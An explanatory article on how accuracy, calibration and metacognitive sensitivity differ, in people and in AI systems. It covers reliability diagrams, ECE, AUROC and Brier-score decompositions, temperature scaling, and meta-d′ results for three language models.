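# Accuracy and confidence: how people and AI systems can perform well and still be poorly calibrated

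## What accuracy, confidence and calibration mean

In the study of decision-making, confidence is an estimate of how likely one's own answer is to be correct. Psychologists have compared people's confidence with their performance since the 1880s, and computer scientists now make the same comparison for AI systems. Suppose that Ruth and Tom each answer 100 general-knowledge questions and get 70 right. After every answer, they write down how likely they think it is to be correct. Tom writes 70% every time. Ruth writes 90% for 60 of her answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Only Ruth's estimates would help someone decide which answers to look up, because Tom's are all the same.

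Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Stated confidence is the probability or rating, in words or numbers, that a person or model gives for its own answer being correct. In *Confidence and metacognition*, Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe an answer as a judgement about the world and a confidence rating as a judgement about that answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated person gives 80% confidence to a set of answers, 80% of them are correct. People and models are overconfident when their average confidence is higher than their accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

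By these definitions, Ruth and Tom do equally well. Each has an average confidence of 70%, and each is right exactly as often as their numbers imply. They differ in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. (Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking.) One common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Tom's AUROC is 0.5, the value when confidence carries no information about correctness, and Ruth's is about 0.79. Sensitivity tends to rise as a task gets easier, so comparing people whose accuracy differs also requires d′ and meta-d′, which measure task knowledge and self-knowledge on the same scale.

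The word "reliability" has different meanings in different fields. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) lists it among psychologists' names for sensitivity, while weather and climate forecasters use it for calibration.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows calibration, which forecasters call reliability. To draw one, a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence (50–60%, 60–70% and so on) and plots one point for each group, with the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its answers that were correct on the vertical axis. If confidence matches the share correct, the points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence at that level, such as when only 70% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right. A point above it means underconfidence.

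Fleming and Lau give an invented case that makes a useful contrast with Ruth and Tom. A woman gets 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions right. She gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. With 100 questions each, the three people would produce these points:

| Person | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Height of the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
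| Ruth | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Tom | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Fleming and Lau's subject | 90% | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Fleming and Lau's subject | 80% | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The woman's average confidence is 86%, 26 points above her accuracy, so she is badly overconfident. Yet anyone who knew her habit could pick out every one of her mistakes. Her diagram also shows a difference that is not visible in the average. She is slightly underconfident at 90%, since all of those answers are right, and all her overconfidence comes from the answers at 80%.

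Tom's single point sits exactly on the diagonal, which shows that a good diagram can mean little. *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* gives a similar example from meteorology, where a system that always forecasts the long-run frequency of an event is perfectly reliable, even though it may add no information. Small groups can also make the diagram misleading. If a group holds only ten answers at 80% confidence, six or all ten may easily be right by luck. The diagram also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups, a choice that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) criticise as often ad hoc in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. They propose an algorithm that derives the groups from the data, merging neighbours wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises.

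### Where the confidence figures come from

The simplest way to learn how confident someone feels is to ask for a percentage, a rating or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of "4" has little meaning outside the experiment, whereas a researcher can check a probability of 0.7 against how often the person was right when they gave it. Strictly speaking, only probabilities can reveal overconfidence, but ratings can still show whether a person is surer of correct answers than of wrong ones.

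Researchers can infer confidence from behaviour instead of asking for a report. A person may bet on an answer or decline to give one. Rats, which cannot report their confidence, wait longer for a food reward after a choice they are surer of (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). The weakness of such measures is that a bet also depends on the bettor's taste for risk.

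AI systems offer one more source of confidence estimates. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. It writes by choosing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating. Each token in its answer therefore has a token probability, which researchers can read from the model's output layer.

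On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter the model chose serves as its confidence. Longer answers have no single obvious measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several in use, including the likelihood of the whole sequence and a version that corrects for length. In another method, P(True), the model answers, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the researcher takes the probability of the word "true" as the model's confidence. Any of these measures can differ from the confidence the model states. When a model writes "95%", it generates those characters as text, and nothing in the procedure ties the number to the probability of the answer.

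Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Steyvers and Peters compare this method with Asher Koriat's psychological theory that people feel certain when the possible answers that come to mind are consistent with one another.

These signals only partly overlap. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with a measure based on token probabilities in four models and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure still helped predict when a model would decline to answer. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave psychological tasks to both people and models, most models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than people's did, while their token probabilities did about as well as people's reports. The study also had models place wagers, but these were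 hard to interpret as confidence because many models made the same bet throughout, and which bet they made depended mostly on how the option was labelled.

Agreement among repeated answers looks like the most informative signal in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). It had roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence (resolution is the extent to which accuracy differs between confidence levels), but required about ten times as much computation. Its advantage is less clear in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which tested one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 questions from each benchmark. On difficult science questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions the differences could be chance. Earlier comparisons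 also conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* attributes part of this conflict to method, because the better signal can change with how researchers make the comparison, even for the same answers. A report that a model "is overconfident" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

### Three claims about poor confidence

A report that someone's confidence is poor may mean that it is too high or too low on average, that it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, or that it differs between two conditions with the same accuracy. Each of these can be true without the others.

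Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was overconfident on average when answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Its confidence, measured by token probabilities, exceeded its accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.778, about the same as Ruth's, so its confidence scores, though too high on average, were still fairly informative about which answers were right.

Without further evidence, overconfidence of this sort may reflect only a habit of giving high ratings. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, makes this objection to early research on calibration, which found many cases of overconfidence and underconfidence but could seldom explain them. If Ruth added ten points to every confidence rating, turning 90% into 100% and 40% into 50%, her average confidence would rise to 80% and she would count as overconfident, but her ratings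 would separate her right answers from her wrong ones exactly as well as before. Fleming and Lau describe the reverse, a person who marks every answer "low confidence" out of shyness and so hides whatever self-knowledge they have. Steyvers and Peters note that ratings that look too low can even be the best policy when confident mistakes have serious consequences.

Uninformative confidence is a separate failing, which Tom has despite his perfect calibration. Some small language models have a cruder form of it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. On some material, people are even less accurate when they are more confident. In the experiments of *Positive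 and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*, subjects studied words from categories and then took a recognition test. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for words they had studied, but the same procedure and materials also produced negative correlations. A person's sensitivity therefore depends on the set of questions, and a good result on one set may not carry over to the next.

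A confidence-accuracy dissociation is a difference in confidence between two conditions or systems that accuracy does not explain. In Rahnev's example, someone looking at blurry pictures of fruit tells apples from oranges as accurately as apples from peaches, but is consistently more confident about the first pair. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot account for this, because it would raise confidence for both pairs. Such a habit is harder to rule out when comparing two people, or two models, with equal scores, since one of them may simply use higher numbers.

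### Tulving's picture halves

Rahnev considers a 1981 study of recognition memory by the psychologist Endel Tulving to be perhaps the earliest known dissociation between accuracy and confidence. Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski (2017) describe the design in *Confidence in Forced-Choice Recognition*. Participants studied halves of pictures, then saw two halves side by side and had to choose the one they had studied. Sometimes the wrong option, the distractor, was the other half of the same picture, so the two options looked much alike. Sometimes it was the unseen half of a different picture from the study list, so it resembled something in the participant's memory but not the option beside it. Other pairs had a distractor from an entirely new picture, and these were the easiest, as La Voy reports in *Effect of Picture Similarity on Recognition Memory*.

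People were more accurate but less confident when the distractor was the other half of the same picture than when it resembled another studied picture. This is a stronger result than unequal confidence at equal accuracy, because it could not happen if confidence simply rose with accuracy.

One explanation, which Zawadzka and colleagues attribute to work by Clark in 1997, assumes that people choose the more familiar option and base their confidence on how much more familiar it is. Two halves of one picture share a good deal of content, so what makes one feel familiar also makes the other feel familiar, and the difference between them varies little from pair to pair. Because this difference is small but steady, the wrong half seldom feels more familiar, which keeps accuracy high, but the right half seldom feels much more familiar, which keeps confidence low. Zawadzka and colleagues' own experiments,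 with pairs of words, suggested instead that people base their confidence on the strength of their memory for the chosen option alone.

Heathcote, Freeman and colleagues replicated the finding with photographs of faces in *A dissociation between similarity effects in episodic face recognition*. Odyniec, Zawadzka and Hanczakowski are now repeating it over several rounds of testing, in *Confidence-Accuracy Dissociations in Forced-Choice Recognition*, to see whether experience with the test changes people's confidence. Tulving considered the confidence result to be of "secondary interest".

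Confidence can shift in this way and still be informative. Chandler (1994), in *Studying related pictures can reduce accuracy, but increase confidence*, analysed 14 experiments in which people studied part of a photograph of a nature scene, such as a lake, and later had to tell it from a new part of the same photograph. For some scenes they had also studied a third part. This never improved accuracy and sometimes harmed it, but it tended to raise confidence. In one experiment accuracy fell from 82% to 74% while median confidence rose from 3.92 to 4.25 on a six-point scale. Even so, 95% of the 300 participants were more confident in their correct choices than in their wrong ones. Studying the third part raised confidence in both, but more in the wrong ones.

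## Why high accuracy does not make confidence informative

High accuracy justifies high average confidence, but it does not show that a system's confidence in a particular answer can be trusted. If a system gets 90% of questions right, its average confidence should be 90%, and anyone who knows its accuracy can expect about 100 errors in the next 1,000 answers. That estimate helps people decide whether to use the system and how many mistakes to plan for, but it does not help them find which answers are wrong.

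Four imaginary systems, each right on 900 of 1,000 questions, show how much accuracy leaves open.

| System | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A | 90% for every answer |
| B | 100% for 800 answers, all correct, and 50% for 200 answers, half of them correct |
| C | 99% for every answer |
| D | 100% for every correct answer and 99% for every wrong one |

Suppose a user has time to check 200 answers from each system. With B, the user can find all 100 mistakes by checking the answers with 50% confidence. With D, checking only the 100 answers with 99% confidence is enough to find every mistake. The confidence levels of A and C don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so the user has to pick answers at random and will find about 20 of the mistakes.

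Some real systems are somewhat like A and C. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a study of language models in which more than 78% of confidence ratings on a 0–100 scale were one of three round numbers.

### Three scores for confidence

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of answers:

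ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

N is the total number of answers, and Σ means "add up over all groups". For group k, nₖ is the number of answers, aₖ the accuracy and cₖ the average confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses 15 groups of equal width. C has a single group, with confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.90, so its ECE is 0.09. A and B both have an ECE of 0, because their accuracy at each confidence level equals that confidence.

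As a formula, the AUROC defined earlier is

AUROC = P(correct answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the measure this way to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. Those scans form 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs, and the abnormal scan had the higher rating in 89.3% of them, counting each tie as half. For confidence, correct answers replace the abnormal scans and wrong answers replace the normal ones. B's 900 correct and 100 wrong answers form 90,000 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 80,000 pairs and ties in the other 10,000, so the AUROC is 85,000 / 90,000, or 0.94.

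The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A's confidence differs from yᵢ by 0.1 on 900 answers and by 0.9 on the other 100, which gives (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.09.

| System | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
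|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| D | 0.099 | 1 | 0.098 |

A and B have the same perfect ECE, just as calibration did not distinguish Tom from Ruth, and D has the worst ECE. Cacioli uses a similar pair of imaginary models to argue that the less useful model can have the better ECE.

AUROC has the opposite weakness. Any change that preserves the order of the ratings, such as Ruth's extra ten points, leaves it the same. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) stresses this limitation. Because of it, AUROC is the same for A and C, and D gets a perfect 1 even though anyone who took D's 99% literally would believe 100 wrong answers.

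The Brier score correctly ranks B first, but it gives C and D almost the same value, even though C's confidence contains no information about individual answers and D's identifies every mistake.

### Scores that reward true probabilities

The Brier score has an advantage over ECE because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. That paper gave the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores as examples, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026).

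A short calculation shows why the Brier score qualifies. Suppose that someone's true probability of being correct is p, and they report r. With probability p the answer is correct and the penalty is (1 − r)², and otherwise the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on r, and the first is smallest when r equals p. Without the squares, the penalty would be the plain distance between confidence and outcome, and a person with a true probability of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Researchers also use proper scoring rules as rewards when training language models.

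By contrast, a forecaster can get a better ECE by discarding information. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a case where the true probabilities all differ and lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each one exactly never repeats a number. If answers are grouped only when their reported probabilities are identical, each group holds one answer, with an accuracy of 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least one third. A forecaster who reports 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero.

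Wider groups shrink this penalty but do not remove the incentive. If Ruth replaced all her ratings with their average, her ECE would become the gap between her average confidence and her accuracy. That gap can never be larger than her original ECE, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for the other calibration measures known at the time. They also construct one exception, a measure that splits the confidence scale in two, squares the total error on each side and averages the result over all possible splits. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

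### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines three quantities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. With a for overall accuracy, and a group for each distinct confidence level, the formulas are:

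- reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − cₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple account of these terms. Reliability is the improvement in the Brier score when the original ratings are recalibrated, meaning that each rating is replaced with the accuracy of the answers that received it. Uncertainty is the Brier score when every answer is given the overall accuracy as its rating. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated ratings beat these constant ratings. Bröcker extended the decomposition to every proper scoring rule in 2009.

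Uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all four systems, so they differ only in the other two parts.

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.008 | 0 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.098 | 0.09 | 0 |

The split separates C from D. Recalibration lowers C's 99% to 90%, which makes C identical to A, and further recalibration can't improve it. For D, recalibration lowers the 99% to 0% and leaves the 100% unchanged, which makes D perfect.

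Coarse grouping can hide this difference again. If D's ratings of 99% and 100% fall into the same group, the diagram shows a single point with 99.9% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the measured resolution drops to zero. The three parts then add up to 0.0998 instead of the true Brier score of 0.0980. Siegert explains that grouping in effect replaces each rating with its group's average, so the parts add up to the Brier score of those averages.

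Researchers who look only at calibration error can choose the wrong method. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers and found the lowest calibration error with a form of histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-analysed their predictions with a version of Murphy's split. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, binning cut the miscalibration part of the score by more than 90%, averaged over seven classifiers. But it also cut resolution by about 80%, more than doubled the Brier score and reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Binning changed the answers as well as the confidence, so this comparison does not hold accuracy constant, but a ranking by calibration error alone would still have put binning first. The loss of resolution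 was avoidable, because a smoothed version of another method, isotonic regression, reduced miscalibration and kept resolution intact.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, are a real case close to A. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that newer agents' confidence matches their success rates much better than earlier agents' did. But on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general-purpose assistants, their ability to tell which tasks they would fail had stagnated or declined. Their users therefore know how often the agents fail but get no warning about a particular task.

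There are also milder versions of D. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models to judge their own progress while acting as embodied agents, which perceive and act in a physical or simulated environment. The models were generally overconfident, but AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, so some models' ratings separated right from wrong judgements well. Those figures pool many runs, and ratings may distinguish easy runs from hard ones without showing where in a run the errors are. Within single runs, most models' ratings still separated right from wrong judgements to some extent, but Gemini's were close to chance.

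### The ceiling effect

Now take a system that gives 100% confidence to every answer. Its diagram has one point, with confidence 1 and a height equal to its accuracy, so

ECE = 1 − accuracy

If a system always reports 100% confidence, its ECE is 0.30 at 70% accuracy, 0.10 at 90% and 0.02 at 98%. The ECE falls because higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. The system's AUROC stays at 0.5 throughout, so the lower ECE does not mean that it has become better at judging its own answers.

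Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that ECE "may decrease trivially as accuracy improves" during training. They therefore add a measure that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure isolates overconfidence but does not remove the ceiling effect, because it equals ECE for a system that always gives 100% confidence.

Guo and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in real classifiers. Most of their networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%, but two had values below 1%. One classified house numbers in street photographs, with an error rate of 1.98% and an ECE of 0.44%. The other classified Reuters news articles, with an error rate of 2.97% and an ECE of 0.85%. These ECEs were ordinary relative to the error rates, so the two networks had little miscalibration mainly because they made few mistakes.

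The Brier score has a ceiling effect too. At 98% accuracy, a system that gives every answer 98% confidence scores 0.0196, and one that always gives 100% scores 0.02. A system that gives 100% to every correct answer and 0% to every wrong one would score 0, only 0.02 better than constant certainty. Forecasters therefore use a skill score, which rescales the result so that 0 means no better than a constant forecast and 1 means perfect. B's skill score is 1 − 0.05/0.09, or 0.44, while A's is 0 and those of C and D are about −0.09. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible with many forecasts.

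AUROC has no such ceiling, but at high accuracy it becomes noisy. A system with 98% accuracy on 500 questions makes ten mistakes, and its AUROC depends heavily on the confidence it happened to give those ten answers.

The uncertainty term in the Brier score is largest at 50% accuracy and is the same at 25% as at 75%, so below 50% it shrinks as accuracy falls. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this score as a baseline for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which stated their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five of the models scored worse than the guesser. The study also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence because the two models had the same Brier score to three decimal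 places, 0.103.

### Changing confidence without changing answers

A classifier's confidence can also change while every answer stays the same. A typical classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Temperature rescaling divides all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before this step:

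probability of answer j = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σ exp(zᵢ / T)

Suppose that three answers have scores (z) of 4, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Answer with score 4 | Answer with score 1 | Answer with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number, called the temperature, does not change their order, so the classifier chooses the same answer at every temperature. Changing the temperature can therefore move its confidence from 74% to 99.7% without changing its accuracy.

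Guo and colleagues used this to correct overconfident networks, by choosing the temperature that gave the best probabilities on a separate set of examples. For one network with 110 layers, tested on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3% without a single answer changing. The same adjustment in reverse would make a well-calibrated network overconfident, again at no cost in accuracy. (A language model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities is different, since a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common and can change the answer.)

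Rescaling a model's scores by a temperature does little to make its confidence more informative. When every question has two options, rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, the ranking can change. But if a classifier gives every question the same three scores, it will have the same confidence in every answer at any temperature. In tests with language-model agents, Raghu and colleagues found that recalibration could change a proper score substantially while measures based on ranking barely changed.

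### Whether confidence matters at 98% accuracy

Even when a system is right 98% of the time, its confidence can still matter in tasks with many steps. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with a probability of 98%, the whole task succeeds with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Confidence may hardly matter for single answers where a mistake does little harm.

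Informative confidence could change that figure considerably. Suppose the system gives low confidence to 5% of its steps, these contain nine tenths of its errors, and a person checks and corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing the task rises to about 90%, with an average of two or three checks per task. If the system instead gives 98% confidence to every step, the person has to pick 5% of the steps at random to check, and the chance of success rises only to about 38%.

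In practice, the steps in a task are seldom independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more than 36% of tasks will finish without an error. An agent can also sometimes repair a mistake that it notices. But one mistake can lead to others. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that when an agent misjudges its own competence, the resulting decision affects later steps, and the agent pursues a flawed plan or misses a chance to correct it.

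The objection also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the test, but people may turn to an AI system mainly for questions they find hard. If accuracy drops to 70% on harder questions, a system that still gives 98% confidence to every answer is overconfident by 28 points, and users can't detect the drop from its output. Gaps of this size occur on difficult material. Ma and colleagues tested several language models on problems from two years of the American Mathematics Competitions, and every model had an ECE above 0.3.

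### Errors that cancel between groups of questions

Good calibration across a whole test can hide bad calibration within its parts. Suppose that half of A's 1,000 questions are about geography and half are about law, and that A answers 490 of the geography questions correctly and 410 of the law questions. A still gives every answer 90% confidence, and its overall ECE is still 0. But it is underconfident by 8 points in geography, where it is right 98% of the time, and overconfident by 8 points in law, where it is right 82% of the time. A lawyer who relied on the overall result would expect 50 errors in the 500 law answers, but there are 90.

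Treating such different answers alike worsens the score by an amount that statisticians call grouping loss. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* credits Kull and Flach (2015) with a finer decomposition in which grouping loss is one of four parts. If A gave 98% in geography and 82% in law, its Brier score would fall from 0.09 to 0.084, although its ECE could not improve. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes calibration as relative to the information that a score preserves. When a system compresses what it has about a question into one number, it can lose information, and no calibration check on that number will reveal the loss.

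In the experiment by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of books. It was slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The strongest models also tended to be underconfident on those questions, giving 25% confidence when their guesses were right far more often than that. In an average over all the questions, this underconfidence offsets part of any overconfidence elsewhere.

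## Measuring self-knowledge separately from task knowledge

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill at a task from skill at judging one's own answers. The theory describes mathematically how someone chooses between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain.

### Two curves and a boundary

Suppose Maya reads 1,000 sentences. Someone has deleted "the" from half of them, and she has to decide whether each sentence is damaged or intact. She judges each one by how odd it sounds. Damaged sentences sound odder on average, but some intact sentences are clumsy and some damaged ones read smoothly, so she can't get every answer right.

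Signal detection theory treats the oddness of each sentence as a number drawn from one of two bell-shaped curves (normal distributions), one for intact sentences and one for damaged ones. In the simplest version, both curves have the same spread. Maya sets a boundary and answers "damaged" whenever a sentence sounds odder than that. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means the curves overlap less.

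Nobody else can observe how odd a sentence sounds to Maya, but a researcher can calculate d′ from her answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Maya's hit rate is the share of damaged sentences that she calls damaged, and her false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that she calls damaged. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If her hit rate is 84% and her false-alarm rate is 16%, her d′ is about 1 − (−1), or 2.

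When the boundary lies halfway between the curves, a d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 gives 84%. Suppose Maya becomes more cautious and calls a sentence damaged only if it sounds very odd. She might catch 50% of the damaged sentences and mislabel only 2% of the intact ones. Her accuracy drops to 74%, but her d′ is still 2, because she can tell the two kinds of sentence apart as well as before.

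### Confidence as distance from the boundary

The same picture gives an account of confidence. A sentence just past the boundary could easily have come from either curve, while one far from the boundary almost certainly came from the nearer curve. If the boundary is halfway between the curves and both kinds of sentence are equally common, the heights of the curves at a distance x from the boundary give

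probability of being correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′ × x))

The probability that a choice is correct is 50% at the boundary. One standard deviation away, it is 73% if d′ is 1 and 88% if d′ is 2. In this theory, an ideal observer's confidence always follows this probability, and so uses all the information in the evidence.

Even an ideal observer's confidence separates right from wrong answers better as d′ rises. Wrong answers come from the part of each curve that spills over the boundary. When d′ is large, only a thin tail spills over, and most of it stays close to the boundary, where confidence is low. When d′ is small, the evidence behind wrong answers reaches almost as far from the boundary as the evidence behind correct ones. For an ideal observer with a halfway boundary and finely graded confidence, the figures are:

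| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Suppose Maya has a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.72, while Leo has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66. Maya's ratings are more useful for finding mistakes. But her AUROC is well below the 0.80 that her evidence would allow, while Leo's is as high as his evidence allows. To compare how well they judge their own answers, a researcher needs a measure with no "built-in relation" to performance, a phrase Fleming and Lau quote from the psychologist Thomas Nelson.

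### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed such a measure, meta-d′, in 2012. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a person gave. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4 would have an AUROC of 0.72, so Maya's meta-d′ is about 1.4. The M-ratio, which measures metacognitive efficiency, is meta-d′ divided by d′. Maya's is 1.4/2, or 0.7, and Leo's is 1.

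In practice, researchers estimate meta-d′ from the full pattern of ratings rather than from the AUROC:

1. They count how often each confidence level accompanies each answer, separately for the two kinds of sentence.
2. They calculate d′ and the position of the boundary from the answers alone, ignoring confidence.
3. They consider ideal observers with different values of d′, each with a boundary in the same relative position and with cutoffs that turn distance into ratings.
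4. They choose the observer that makes the actual ratings most probable. Its d′ is the person's meta-d′.

A Bayesian version of this procedure also gives a range of plausible values and copes better with sparse data.

The software package *metasignal* (2026) includes a simulated observer whose confidence is its distance from the decision boundary, sorted into four levels. Over 800 trials, the program estimates a d′ of 1.93 and a meta-d′ of 1.84, which gives an M-ratio of 0.96. The observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its decision, without loss, so its true M-ratio is 1 and the shortfall is due to chance. Sorting confidence into four levels creates many ties, which slightly lowers the AUROC, but it does not systematically lower the M-ratio because the ideal observer in the fit uses the same four levels.

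On the usual interpretation, a ratio below 1 means a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers less well than the evidence would allow, perhaps because some of the evidence was lost or distorted before they gave a rating. A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost, and a ratio above 1 means the person based their confidence partly on information they didn't use in their answer, as when someone presses the wrong key and notices at once.

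### Three language models on two-choice tasks

Maya's task comes from an experiment with language models. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that most earlier research on how well models' confidence tracks correctness did not account for how well the models did the task. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all released in 2025, on at least 10,000 sentences or phrases per task. The models judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

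| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 |
| Positive or negative | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Positive or negative | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| Deleted word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 |
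| Deleted word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Deleted word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

All nine M-ratios were clearly below 1. On positive and negative phrases, the three models performed almost equally well, with nearly the same d′. But DeepSeek's M-ratio was much lower than the other two, so its confidence was less informative.

The deleted-word task shows why the correction matters, because most of GPT-5's apparent lead in self-knowledge disappears in the M-ratios. GPT-5's d′ was more than double the others'. For an ideal observer, its meta-d′ of 2.35 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84, while the other models' values correspond to about 0.64. GPT-5's M-ratio was still higher, but Servajean and Servajean treated differences of less than about 5% as negligible, and the plausible range for each comparison included differences that small. Mistral's ratio is especially uncertain,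 with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.81, and the model used almost exclusively two of the five confidence levels on this task.

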